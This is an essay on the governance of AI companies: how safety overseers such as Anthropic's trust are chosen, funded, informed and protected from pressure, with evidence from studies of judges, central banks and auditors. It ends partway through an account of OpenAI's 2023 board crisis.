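### Selection by executives or by outside shareholders

Executives know what the job requires, but the overseer is supposed to restrain them. In companies without a controlling shareholder, US reforms have gradually reduced the chief executive's influence over the choice of directors, for instance by leaving nominations to committees of independent directors. Executives at some AI companies still have a say. Anthropic's president sits on the company's nominations committee, and OpenAI's sitting directors, who include its chief executive, Sam Altman, choose new ones.

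*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) addresses companies such as Google and Meta, whose founders have enough votes to elect the directors. A director there may count as independent because she has no other connection to the founder, even though the founder chose her and decides whether she stays. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that a few directors should answer to the other shareholders, who could at least veto the appointment, re-election or dismissal of these directors, and perhaps elect them.

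These directors would be a small part of the board and would have a leading role only when the founder's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, so founders could still set the company's strategy. Bebchuk and Hamdani give the example of Google's 2012 plan to issue shares without votes, which let it raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms. Two directors elected by outside shareholders, or subject to their veto, would have had more reason to resist. The United Kingdom, Italy and Israel have introduced versions of the idea.

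Delaware has moved in the opposite direction. Since 2025, its courts have had to defer to independent directors, even directors whom the controlling shareholder elected, on most decisions that involve a conflict with that shareholder. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, call the case for this "untenable". They would have courts defer only to directors whose appointment was approved by a majority of the outside shareholders, and would still require a shareholder vote for some decisions, including changes to the company's charter.

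The proposal protects investors from founders, but in the launch example investors and founders may want the same thing. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has some reason to be more careful, because a serious attack would hurt its other holdings too. But I doubt this would decide many elections, since few fund managers have time to study how a model responds to questions about pathogens.

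### Selection by the sitting overseers

The members of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors. Executives and investors can't appoint anyone, and the members making the choice know what the work involves. A group that cares about safety can pass that concern on for many years, even if the company's owners lose interest. Pakistan's commission gives this method some support, because judges there mostly chose other judges and the rulings improved. But the commission also had members from outside the judiciary. And judges publish their decisions, so lawyers could see whether the new appointees were any good, whereas a trust does much of its work in private.

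The first members matter a great deal because they choose their successors, who then choose the next members. The first trustees picked by Anthropic's board included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, so a company's founders can evidently use this power well. But a less careful company could fill the first seats with friends. After that, any three of the five trustees could agree to fill every vacancy with an ally.

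A group can also drift without anyone planning it, since people tend to pick those they know and like. Suppose each set of trustees is only 80% as willing to refuse the executives as the set before it. After the whole group has been replaced three times, that willingness would be down to 51% of its original level (0.8^3). At the rate trustees have left Anthropic's trust so far, this could take about nine years. The group could also drift the other way, towards trustees who block harmless models, and that would be just as hard for outsiders to correct.

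Consultation with the company can speed up the drift. If executives could reject as many candidates as they wanted, they could wait for one they liked, which is almost as good as choosing. A safer rule would give them two weeks to comment in writing and leave the decision to the trustees. Excluding executives completely would be a mistake, because they might know of a real conflict of interest.

### Selection by outside bodies

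Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that directors should answer to the people who might be hurt by a decision involving a conflict of interest. For AI safety, those people include the public, and a company could ask outside institutions to choose trustees on the public's behalf. In a trust with five seats, the sitting trustees might fill two, while a national academy of sciences, a public health association and a computer science society each filled one. Executives who had befriended both of the sitting trustees' choices would still need a third vote for a majority.

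These institutions may know little about running a company, accept donations from AI companies, or give the seat to a distinguished member as an honour. A government agency would bring more authority but also politics, because a government may want its country's companies to launch before foreign competitors. Dividing the seats among several institutions limits the harm from one bad choice but can produce a group that has trouble working together.

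The timing of the choice matters too. If a seat becomes vacant a month before the launch of a dangerous model, everyone involved will want to know how each candidate would vote on it. The institutions could avoid this by keeping two approved candidates in reserve for each seat, so that the vacancy would go within days to someone they had chosen before anyone knew about the model.

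## Can the prospect of a later job undo the other protections?

Rules on salary, tenure and removal protect an overseer only while she serves. They don't limit what anyone can offer her afterwards, and she may start thinking about her next job years before she leaves.

A later job can be worth far more to a director than her fee. Suppose the director with the deciding vote on the launch earns $200,000 a year and believes that a yes vote would add ten percentage points to her chance of becoming an executive at the company. She could believe this without anyone promising her the job or even mentioning it. If the job would pay her $2 million a year more than her other options for five years, the extra chance is worth $1 million to her on average, or five years of fees.

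### Indian judges and government posts

India's Supreme Court is a good case for studying this effect because its judges already have several of the other protections. Since the mid-1990s, sitting judges have chosen new ones with no active role for the government, and each judge serves until age 65. After that, the constitution bars them from practising law in any Indian court. The largest employer of retired judges is the national government, which appoints them to bodies such as the Law Commission and the Press Council.

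In *Jobs for justice(s)*, Aney, Dam and Ko (2017) examined whether the hope of such a post affected rulings. They compared judges who would retire at least a year before the next general election with judges who would retire closer to it. A government usually took about a year to give a retired judge a post, so judges in the second group could not be sure that the government they had helped would still be in power by then. Birthdays determine when judges retire and a computer assigns most cases at random, so neither the retirement date nor the assignment of those cases should depend on a judge's opinions.

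The study covered 661 cases from 1999 to 2014 that involved the government and were each heard by two judges. Law students read the judgments and recorded who won. Aney and colleagues treated a case as politically important if the government sent one of its two most senior lawyers, as it did in 44 cases.

Each judge with enough time left to receive a reward raised the government's chance of winning an important case, relative to an ordinary one, by about 35 percentage points. The estimates imply that the government was about 32 points more likely to win an important case than an ordinary one when both judges had enough time, and that there was almost no difference when only one did. The effect came mainly from judges who wrote the judgment. Judges who wrote judgments favouring the government in important cases were also more likely to get a prestigious post later. Aney and colleagues reached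 the same main conclusions in the version they published in 2021.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on only 44 important cases. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individual judges, the estimate fell to about 25 points and could more easily have been due to chance. Judges who retired shortly before an election got government posts about as often as the others (9 of 14, compared with 31 of 60), so they may have had more reason to hope for a post than the researchers assumed.

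### American judges who might be promoted

Federal appeals judges in the United States have life tenure and a guaranteed salary. The president can't easily punish them, but he can nominate them to the Supreme Court. *Courting the President* (Black and Owens, 2016) compared how appeals judges on presidents' shortlists voted during Supreme Court vacancies with how they voted at other times. *Data on the contender judges from Black and Owens (2016)* lists 68 of these judges.

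Black and Owens found that during a vacancy, a shortlisted judge's chance of voting for the federal government rose from 27% to 54%, and the chance of voting in line with the president's ideology rose from 42% to 51%. Appeals judges who had never been on a shortlist did not change how they voted, so the kinds of cases heard during vacancies probably don't explain the result. But if presidents shortlisted judges because of how they had voted during a vacancy, some of the pattern would reflect the president's choice rather than the judge's ambition.

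Shortlisted judges also became more likely to dissent, with the probability rising from 8% to 18%. Black and Owens think the judges dissented to show the president their exact views, without the compromises of a joint opinion. Ambition could be just as hard to recognise in an overseer, because a lone dissent usually looks like independence. A director who wanted to run a government AI agency might vote against harmless models to build a reputation for toughness.

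### Japanese judges and their next posting

Japan's constitution forbids cutting a judge's salary during a term, but the Secretariat, a personnel office that answers to the Supreme Court, decides how fast judges move up the pay scale. In 1989 that scale ran from 190,600 to 1,115,000 yen a month. The Secretariat could leave a judge on the same step for years without breaking the salary guarantee. It also decides where judges go when they change posts, which most do about every three years.

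Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, traced what happened to judges who went against the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan from 1955 to 1993. They accounted for education in all four comparisons below. In the first three, they also accounted for seniority, productivity and the quality of each judge's earlier posts.

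| What they compared | Judges | Judges at odds with the party | What happened to those judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings on whether Japan's military and the US bases were constitutional | 47 | 5 ruled against them | Fewer prestigious posts over the next decade |
| Rulings on voting districts that favoured rural areas | 89 | 7 struck them down before the mid-1980s | More time in branch offices |
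| Orders blocking government actions, 1961–1970 | 130 | 42 blocked a national agency | Fewer prestigious posts |
| Membership of a leftist lawyers' group | About 500 | 140 belonged to it | About a year longer to reach a post linked to higher pay |

The last result disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and the first two depend on only a few judges. The 42 judges who blocked a national agency provide firmer evidence.

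Other scholars doubt that politicians were behind this. Ramseyer and Rasmusen quote the legal scholar John Haley's view that politicians "have long ignored the courts" and that the judges who run the system have worked hard to preserve its autonomy. They concede that most observers would agree with him. If he is right, cautious senior judges might have passed over bolder colleagues without pressure from the party.

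Ramseyer and Rasmusen answer that caution alone doesn't explain the pattern. The penalty for striking down rural districts disappeared in the mid-1980s, after party leaders had decided to seek urban votes instead. Judges also faced no penalty for blocking local governments, many of which the party no longer controlled.

The dispute is hard to settle because Japan's Supreme Court doesn't give reasons for its personnel decisions (Foote 2011, *The Supreme Court and the Push for Transparency in Lower Court Appointments*). Ramseyer's later assessment, in *The Japanese Judiciary* (2019), is milder and describes the courts as largely honest and meritocratic, with a personnel office that mostly rewards good work. He says the office can punish judges for opposition politics but seldom sees a need to, because of the kind of people who choose to become judges.

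A judge who fears being posted to a remote branch office has a reason to be careful, whether politicians or senior judges control the posting. Similarly, an overseer might hold back to please fellow directors who choose committee chairs, even if the executives never get involved.

### Central bankers and their future employers

An official's prospective employers may have nothing to do with the government or company the official is supposed to resist. The political scientist Christopher Adolph calls these employers "shadow principals". For central bankers, they are mainly private banks, which can offer well-paid jobs, and governments, which can offer senior ones.

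Adolph's *The Missing Politics of Central Banks* summarises the evidence from his 2013 book on central bankers in rich and developing countries. Where more of the people setting policy had come from private finance, inflation was lower and, in countries with weak labour movements such as the United States and Britain, unemployment was higher. Officials who had come from other parts of government tended to produce the opposite results.

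Adolph gives two reasons for this, which are that bankers learn early in their careers to care a great deal about inflation, and that many central bankers later want jobs from people who will remember their decisions. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* reports that people who have worked in a sector tend to go back to it, which makes the two reasons hard to separate. A former banker might keep inflation low out of conviction, to please a future employer, or for both reasons.

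Adolph argues that legal independence makes the problem worse, because an official with more freedom can do more for a future employer. An AI company's overseer could be in the same position. If executives can't change her fee or remove her, her vote becomes more valuable to an investor who wants a launch approved and has board seats to fill at a dozen other firms.

### From Anthropic's trust to its management

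In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and planned to return to Stanford University in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme.

On 4 August, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of relations with the US and other governments. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). He had been a trustee for less than seven months.

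Neither the January announcement nor Dastin's article mentions a waiting period. Cuéllar left the trust to take the job, so if Anthropic had one, it did not prevent a direct move. Neither source gives his new salary or reports when he and the company began discussing the job, and neither indicates that he stepped back from the trust's work in the meantime. Nothing in either source suggests that the job rewarded anything he did as a trustee, and the company had obvious reasons to hire him. He had worked for three presidential administrations and co-led a study that informed California's AI safety law.

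The possibility of such a move matters even if everyone involved acted well. In Law School Policy Review's *Podcast with Prof Shubhankar Dam* (2026), Dam, who co-wrote the Indian study, distinguishes personal corruption, such as a bribe for a judgment, from institutional corruption, in which incentives lead to bad decisions without anyone making a deal. Anthropic's trustees now know that one of them can become an executive within months. If a trustee says nothing about the pathogen model and joins the company the following spring, outsiders can't tell whether she thought the risk was small, and she can't prove that she did.

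### What would a waiting period change?

Many countries make public servants wait before taking certain jobs but rarely require this of retired judges, according to Aney and colleagues. None of the studies above tests a waiting period directly. The Indian results offer some indirect support for one, because judges apparently favoured the government less when an election would come before it could reward them with a job.

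That delay mattered because Indian governments can lose elections. Anthropic's founders hold half the votes on most matters and could stay in charge for many years, so a short wait might only postpone the reward. If the director in the example discounts future money by 5% a year, a $10 million job that she must wait two years to take is worth about $9.1 million to her today. A five-year wait would reduce that to about $7.8 million. More importantly, it would make it less likely that the same executives would still be there, remember her vote and need her skills.

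A waiting period is harder on an overseer who needs a salary. The company could keep paying her fee during the wait, or give her a pension, so that she wouldn't have to please a future employer to pay her bills. But money may not be the main attraction of a later job. Indian judges want government posts largely for the prestige and the chance to keep influencing policy, and a pension provides neither.

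People appointed near the end of their careers have fewer later jobs to hope for. Japan's ruling party usually appointed Supreme Court justices in their early sixties, and justices had to retire at 70. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the party chose older justices for its own benefit, because they had less time to change their views. An executive could likewise use an age rule to pick someone whose opinions are already settled.

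Older overseers may also perform less well, since Ash and MacLeod found that older judges were cited less often than younger ones. An AI company would have trouble finding such candidates, because few people in their sixties have made a career of testing language models.

Banning people from some later jobs can give the remaining employers more power over them. India's judges can't go back to arguing cases in court, which makes them more dependent on government posts. If an AI company barred its overseers from later working for competitors but not for the company itself, it would become their most attractive future employer.

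### How strict should the rule be?

A lifetime ban on working anywhere in the AI industry would remove most of the temptation but exclude many of the best candidates. A 35-year-old researcher who can judge a safety test for herself would have to give up her career for a part-time post. Those who accepted would mostly be retired, rich or from other fields. Anthropic's trust already has no member who came from AI safety research.

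Some job moves are also useful. A former trustee who becomes an executive may defend safety in meetings that trustees never attend. And the hope of a better job can make people work harder. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* notes that people have argued both that ruling out promotion would make judges more independent and that it would weaken their incentive to excel.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The company could promise not to employ or pay a former overseer for five years, and only someone outside the company could grant an exception. She could still work for a university, a government or a competitor. If an overseer wanted to discuss a job that her votes might affect, she would have to tell her colleagues first and stay out of those votes.

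Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed an exception to hire Cuéllar in August. Being unable to hire him would be a loss, but the company can recruit a head of global affairs from almost anywhere. The trust has only five seats, so the rule would exclude few people, even counting recent former trustees.

The promise would not stop investors or large customers from offering jobs. The trust could instead publish every paid job its former members take within five years of leaving. Aney and colleagues could look for a link between Indian judges' rulings and their later jobs partly because an official gazette announces government appointments.

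## Who should control the overseers' budget, staff and legal defence?

An overseer can have a guaranteed fee, ten years in office and no interest in a later job, and still depend on the executives for her information. Suppose the director with the deciding vote receives a forty-page summary of the safety tests on Friday and has to vote on Tuesday. The people who wrote it work for the chief executive, and the director has no staff or money to check it. If shareholders sue her over a delay, the company will choose her lawyer.

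Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that company directors often work part-time and rely on what management tells them, so they need an independent ally in the company. An ethics board could be that ally, but executives can withhold information from it too. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

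### Courts ask for money every year

The US Constitution protects judges' salaries but not the funding for their clerks, computers or buildings. SCOTUSblog puts the Supreme Court's budget at about $153 million a year. The nine justices' salaries, at roughly $300,000 each, total about $2.7 million, less than 2% of the budget, and Congress can refuse to fund the rest. Wake Up To Politics' *A Supreme Court Role Reversal* describes Justices Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett appearing before Congress to defend the Court's budget request.

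Approving individual expenses can give officials as much influence over an institution as setting its total budget. In the nineteenth century, according to the Federal Judicial Center, Treasury officials reviewed the federal courts' accounts and could reject expenses they thought Congress had not authorised. The Justice Department, which argues the government's cases, also managed the courts' budget for decades, until Congress gave the courts their own administrative office in 1939.

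Toma (1991), in *Congressional Influence and the Supreme Court*, found evidence that Congress used the Court's budget to signal what it thought of the Court's rulings, and that the justices responded. A tight budget doesn't cut the justices' own pay, so it would have to work as a warning rather than a financial penalty. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an election that changes Congress may also lead to new justices, and the budget and the rulings could then change together without either affecting the other.

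The political scientist Tom Clark collected every bill to curb the Supreme Court's powers between 1877 and 2006. He found that the justices struck down fewer federal laws when Congress was hostile, even though most of the bills never passed. An overseer might likewise become more careful after executives merely discuss cutting her staff.

The Federal Reserve doesn't have to ask Congress for money, because it pays its expenses from the interest on its securities and sends what is left to the Treasury. This didn't change when its interest costs began to exceed its earnings in 2022, because it can create the money it spends and recover the losses from later profits before it pays the Treasury again. No overseer in a company could create money, so her fund would need savings.

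### An agency whose head wouldn't ask for money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rules that protect bank customers and borrowers, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The director requests the amount reasonably necessary for the bureau's work, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve pays it from its "combined earnings". Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that Congress deliberately kept the bureau out of the yearly budget process. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the cap by almost half.

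In November 2025 the Justice Department threatened the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's remaining funding without a new law. The bureau is funded from the Federal Reserve's "earnings", and the department argued in a memo that this meant profits, Banking Dive reported. On this reading, the bureau could not legally request money while the Federal Reserve was making losses. Russell Vought, the acting director responsible for requesting the money, adopted this view. He was also the White House budget director, and he did not want the money because he wanted a much weaker bureau.

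Federal judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December. She read "earnings" as all the Federal Reserve's revenue, and noted that the payments had continued without trouble through its loss-making years. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argued that her reading created a serious problem under the constitutional clause that gives Congress control of public spending. In ordinary English "earnings" can mean either revenue or profit, but the ambiguity did no harm for fourteen years because nobody in charge had wanted to use it.

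In March 2026 a second judge, Edward Davila, held that the CFPB's director had no authority to tell the Federal Reserve how to calculate its own earnings. He ordered the bureau to keep requesting money and set no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026). The bureau appealed in May. In late September a judge in Oregon became the third to reject the cutoff, as Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*. The administration had suspended the policy by then, though Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* noted that the policy had almost shut the bureau.

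The administration also tried to weaken the bureau by dismissing nearly two thirds of its employees, but in June 2026 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the dismissals (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The same court declined to immediately approve a newer plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff, and sent it to a lower court for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. Even with full funding, the bureau would not have protected many borrowers without investigators.

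A company could avoid the bureau's first problem by paying its overseers' budget on a fixed date, without waiting for a request. The amount should be a dollar sum that rises with inflation. A promise of "1% of profits" would be much easier to attack, because a company that spends heavily on computing may report no profit for years. The overseers should also hire and dismiss their own staff, so that an executive who can't cut the budget can't remove the staff instead.

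### Who chooses the testers?

With her own budget, the director could pay outside experts to repeat the tests on the pathogen model. But if the company still picked the experts, they would have a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, that tested what happens when firms no longer choose their own auditors.

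Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions on three visits a year. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But factories could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

All 473 eligible factories in two regions entered the experiment. Half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four parts.

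| Part | Old system | New system | Possible equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment | The overseers assign a testing firm by lot |
| Fee | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the work | The overseers' fund pays a fixed fee |
| Checks | Very few | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | A second team reruns some of the tests |
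| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | A bonus for results that a rerun confirms |

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

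The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories improved the most, and Duflo and colleagues think this was because the state reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. Honest reports would probably have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them, and the same is true of reports to an overseer who can't delay a launch.

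The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the result, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package. Assigning auditors at random meant that a factory could no longer dismiss one who found too much. The higher fee gave auditors more to lose, and the repeat visits made lying riskier. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped separately in the second year, but it doesn't come from the experiment's randomization. A company that copied only the central pool and left out the checks could not count on the same result.

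Paying for accuracy is better suited to testers than to overseers, because a second team can check a test result within weeks. If the team reran a random fifth of all safety tests, a firm that falsified five results would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them rerun (1 − 0.8^5).

Random assignment of testers would be harder to copy, since few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. If only three exist and all want other work from the company, choosing one at random won't make it independent. The overseers' fund could pay for a fourth tester, or require testers to refuse other contracts with the company for a few years.

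### What trustees can ask to see

Even an honest tester needs access to the model and to earlier results. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to much, if not all, of this. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that trustees could request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. This is broader than a right to read board papers, because a trustee could presumably also ask for staff time or computing power.

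The company may refuse in some cases, and the lawyers gave two examples: protecting customers' confidential information, and avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the trust. Both are sensible in principle, because a trustee shouldn't be able to read a hospital's conversations with Claude out of curiosity or demand that a hundred engineers stop work to answer a vague question.

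But the trustees might ask for the complete records of the pathogen tests, including conversations in which real users obtained dangerous help. An executive could withhold those conversations as customer data. If the trustees asked for the tests to be repeated on the company's computers, the executive could object to the cost. Either refusal might be sincere, and the launch could happen before anyone settled the dispute. The agreement would work better if it let trustees see customer data with the names removed, required someone outside the company to rule on refusals within a few days, and delayed the launch until then.

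Without such a procedure, the trustees' main response to a refusal is to replace directors. They may have less power to do this than their four seats suggest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that the trustees elect three directors directly but only nominate the fourth. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

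Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the stock market listing would bring out much more information, because investors ask questions and the company wants their trust. That should help with finances and known risks, but it is less likely to help with an unreleased model, since a company has good reasons not to publish details of a test on pathogens. Overseers need a private right to such information because the public can't have it.

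A right to request information also doesn't help overseers who don't know what to request. Caputo's proposed direct line from safety teams to the board would help, especially if the teams had to report every failed test to the overseers and the chief executive at the same time. Two or three people who work only for the trust could read these reports and question the staff who wrote them.

### Who pays if someone sues?

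Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing. The girl was told that surgeons were removing her appendix, and she learned the truth after she had married and tried to have children. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge. Full immunity can thus prevent people harmed by a protected official from claiming damages from that official.

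Directors have weaker protection. A Delaware company may pay a director's legal costs if she acted in good faith, and it must reimburse her if she wins. But if shareholders sue on the company's behalf and she loses or settles, the company generally can't pay the damages for her. Most large companies buy insurance to fill this gap. A serious case could cost $3 million to defend, which is fifteen years of fees at $200,000 a year, so a director's courage may depend on whether she trusts the company and its insurer to pay.

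A company can try to withdraw a promise to cover an overseer's legal costs. Troy Corporation, a chemicals company, changed its bylaws so that it no longer had to advance legal costs to former directors, and then got into a dispute with one. In 2008 a Delaware court let the change apply to him because he had not yet needed the money when it was made. Delaware amended its law the following year, so a company now can't remove such a right after the conduct at issue unless the original rule allowed it to. An overseer should still have the promise in a personal contract, which the board can't change alone.

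Insurance also has gaps. Policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an overseer who leaves needs the cover to continue for several years. Many policies also exclude claims by the company against its own directors. That exclusion could matter a great deal to Anthropic's trustees, because the 2023 design lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings, sue to enforce the trust. The trustees' fund could buy a separate policy that covers such claims and lets each trustee choose her own lawyer.

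Directors of public benefit corporations like Anthropic have some extra protection. Delaware law treats them as having done their duty in balancing profit against other interests if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) reports that a court applied this rule in July 2026 to a company whose lenders had taken control. The court dismissed the shareholders' complaint and held that directors of public benefit corporations don't have to get the highest price in a sale. A director who delayed a launch for safety could probably rely on the same rule. But it protects only informed decisions, so executives who withhold test results from her may also weaken her legal defence.

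Lawsuits can threaten an institution as well as the people in it. In 2013 and 2014 Slovenia's central bank cancelled the shares and some of the bonds of failing banks. A later law made it compensate investors from its own money, and borrow from the government if its reserves were not enough. In September 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may make its central bank pay for serious failures of care, but not so much that the payments interfere with its work and leave it dependent on politicians for money. The country also may not make the bank compensate people merely because their incomes are low, since that would shift the government's own spending onto the bank.

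An AI company's overseers could lose their independence if one lawsuit used up their testing budget. Keeping the money for legal defence in a separate account would prevent this. The overseers should remain personally liable for fraud or bribery, but not for honest mistakes about a model.

### Money that the company can't take back

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, so that a company can't reclaim money because it dislikes a decision. Their board, which rules on posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram, has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta. By the board's count, Meta has also adopted about three quarters of its 300 or more recommendations, at least in part.

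Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019, and expected the money to last about six years. It added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members and staff. Members serve three-year terms, up to three times, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions on content.

Meta can't take back its original gift, but it can decline to give more. The gift covered about $22 million a year. A fund earning 4% a year after inflation would have needed roughly $540 million to pay that amount forever, more than four times what Meta put in. As the money runs down, members have a growing reason to stay on good terms with the company, much like judges nearing the end of a renewable term.

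DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had even less protection. DeepMind, which Google already owned, set up the panel in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals. The reviewers were unpaid public figures, but they had a budget and used it to hire outside experts, including a firm that tested the security of DeepMind's systems. They published two annual reports, and in the second they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, which ended the panel without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers or cut their budget.

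An endowment would avoid the need for renewal. Suppose an AI company's trust needs $12 million a year:

- $7 million for a staff of 20
- $3 million for outside tests
- $1 million for lawyers and insurance
- $1 million for the fees of five trustees

If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation and the trust spends only those earnings, the fund needs $300 million ($12 million divided by 0.04). It would need $400 million at a 3% return and $240 million at 5%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its November valuation, $300 million is 0.02% of its value.

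The endowment shouldn't hold the company's own shares, because a delayed launch would then shrink the overseers' budget. Even without those shares, a 30% fall in markets would reduce the fund to $210 million, and 4% of that is only $8.4 million. The trust would need a reserve or would have to cut its staff, perhaps just when a company short of money was most tempted to skip a test. Salaries for people who can evaluate advanced models could also rise much faster than prices. Whatever the size of the endowment, the overseers would still need the company to give them access to unreleased models.

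A permanent fund also has a political drawback. Overseers who never have to justify their spending could waste money, or commission more tests than they need because they can afford to. An outside auditor could check the accounts, and the trust could publish them, without giving executives any say over the size of the budget.

A company that finds $300 million too much could fund ten years in advance, which would cost about $97 million at the same 4% return. It could then add another year's money every January, so the fund always held enough for about a decade. If a future chief executive stopped the payments, the overseers would have around nine years to find another source of money.

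## Can a company bind itself to overseers it cannot overrule?

An AI company can give its overseers ten-year terms, a guaranteed fee and a fund that executives cannot access. But the company wrote those rules, and whoever holds enough votes may be able to change them. Countries have the same problem, since a government with the power to create an independent court can usually ignore its rulings.

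### Why powerful people leave a check in place

*The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), by William Landes and Richard Posner, treats a law as a deal in which an interest group supports legislators in return for a law it wants. The group will offer more for a law that lasts. Suppose a law is worth $10 million a year to farmers. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new legislature or an obedient court will undo it, the law will last five years on average and be worth about $50 million. If an independent court cuts that risk to 5% by enforcing the law as it was originally meant, the law will last 20 years on average and be worth about $200 million. Legislators therefore gain from a court they can't control. A later legislature might want to undo the farmers' deal, but destroying the court's independence would make its own deals less valuable too.

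An AI company also benefits when people believe its promises. A researcher may accept lower pay because she believes the company will hold back dangerous models, and a regulator may leave it alone for the same reason. Both will value the promise more if the company can't withdraw it. This fits the belief of Anthropic's founders that safety and commercial success go together, as reported by the lawyers who described the trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But the company has less motive to bind itself once it no longer needs anyone to believe the promise.

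Matthew Stephenson asked in *When the Devil Turns* (2003) why people with money and guns would obey judges who have neither. He treated an independent court as insurance for a party that may lose the next election. Suppose two parties want policies at opposite ends of a scale, and a court keeps policy in the middle. Each party loses nothing when it gets its way, 1 when policy stays in the middle, and 4 when its rival gets everything. A ruling party that ignores the court avoids a loss of 1 now, but its rival will ignore the court too when its turn comes, and the first party will then lose 4 instead of 1.

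If each party wins half of all elections, ignoring the court doubles the ruling party's average loss in later terms from 1 to 2. The party should therefore obey the court unless it values the next term less than half as much as this one. If it expects to win 80% of elections, ignoring the court reduces its average later loss from 1 to 0.8, so it gains both now and later. Stephenson's model predicts that independent courts survive where elections are close, parties plan ahead and dislike risk, and judges stay moderate.

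The founders of a young AI company have a reason to want this kind of insurance, because each time they raise money they sell part of the company to new owners who may care less about safety. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders apparently owned slightly less than 2% of the company by early 2026, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Since the company listed its shares in November, however, the founders have held 50.1% of the general vote, so they are more like a party that expects to win every election. They now need the trust mainly as insurance against whoever runs the company after they leave.

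Investors don't get much from either motive. A trust that delays launches may cost them money, so they presumably accepted it as a condition of buying shares they expected to rise. The founders may also have meant what they said. Dario Amodei told TIME in 2024 that AI carries risks that markets don't handle well, such as threats to national security, and that he wanted a company equipped to deal with them. Founders who believe this can create a check on their company, but that belief protects the check only while people who share it are in charge.

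OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015, before they needed billions of dollars, and the law then made it hard to remove the nonprofit's control. The founders never chose to bind investors in this way.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board controlled a for-profit company in which Microsoft held 49%. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit. Fried and Reiter reconstruct the events that followed.

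| Date | The board | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Dismisses Altman as chief executive and director on a video call, saying he was not "consistently candid"; names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim head | Microsoft hears of it minutes beforehand; Brockman resigns |
| 18–19 November | Replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch; tells staff that the dismissal is the only way to defend the mission | Microsoft, other investors and senior managers press for Altman's return; Microsoft then says he and Brockman will lead a new research team there |
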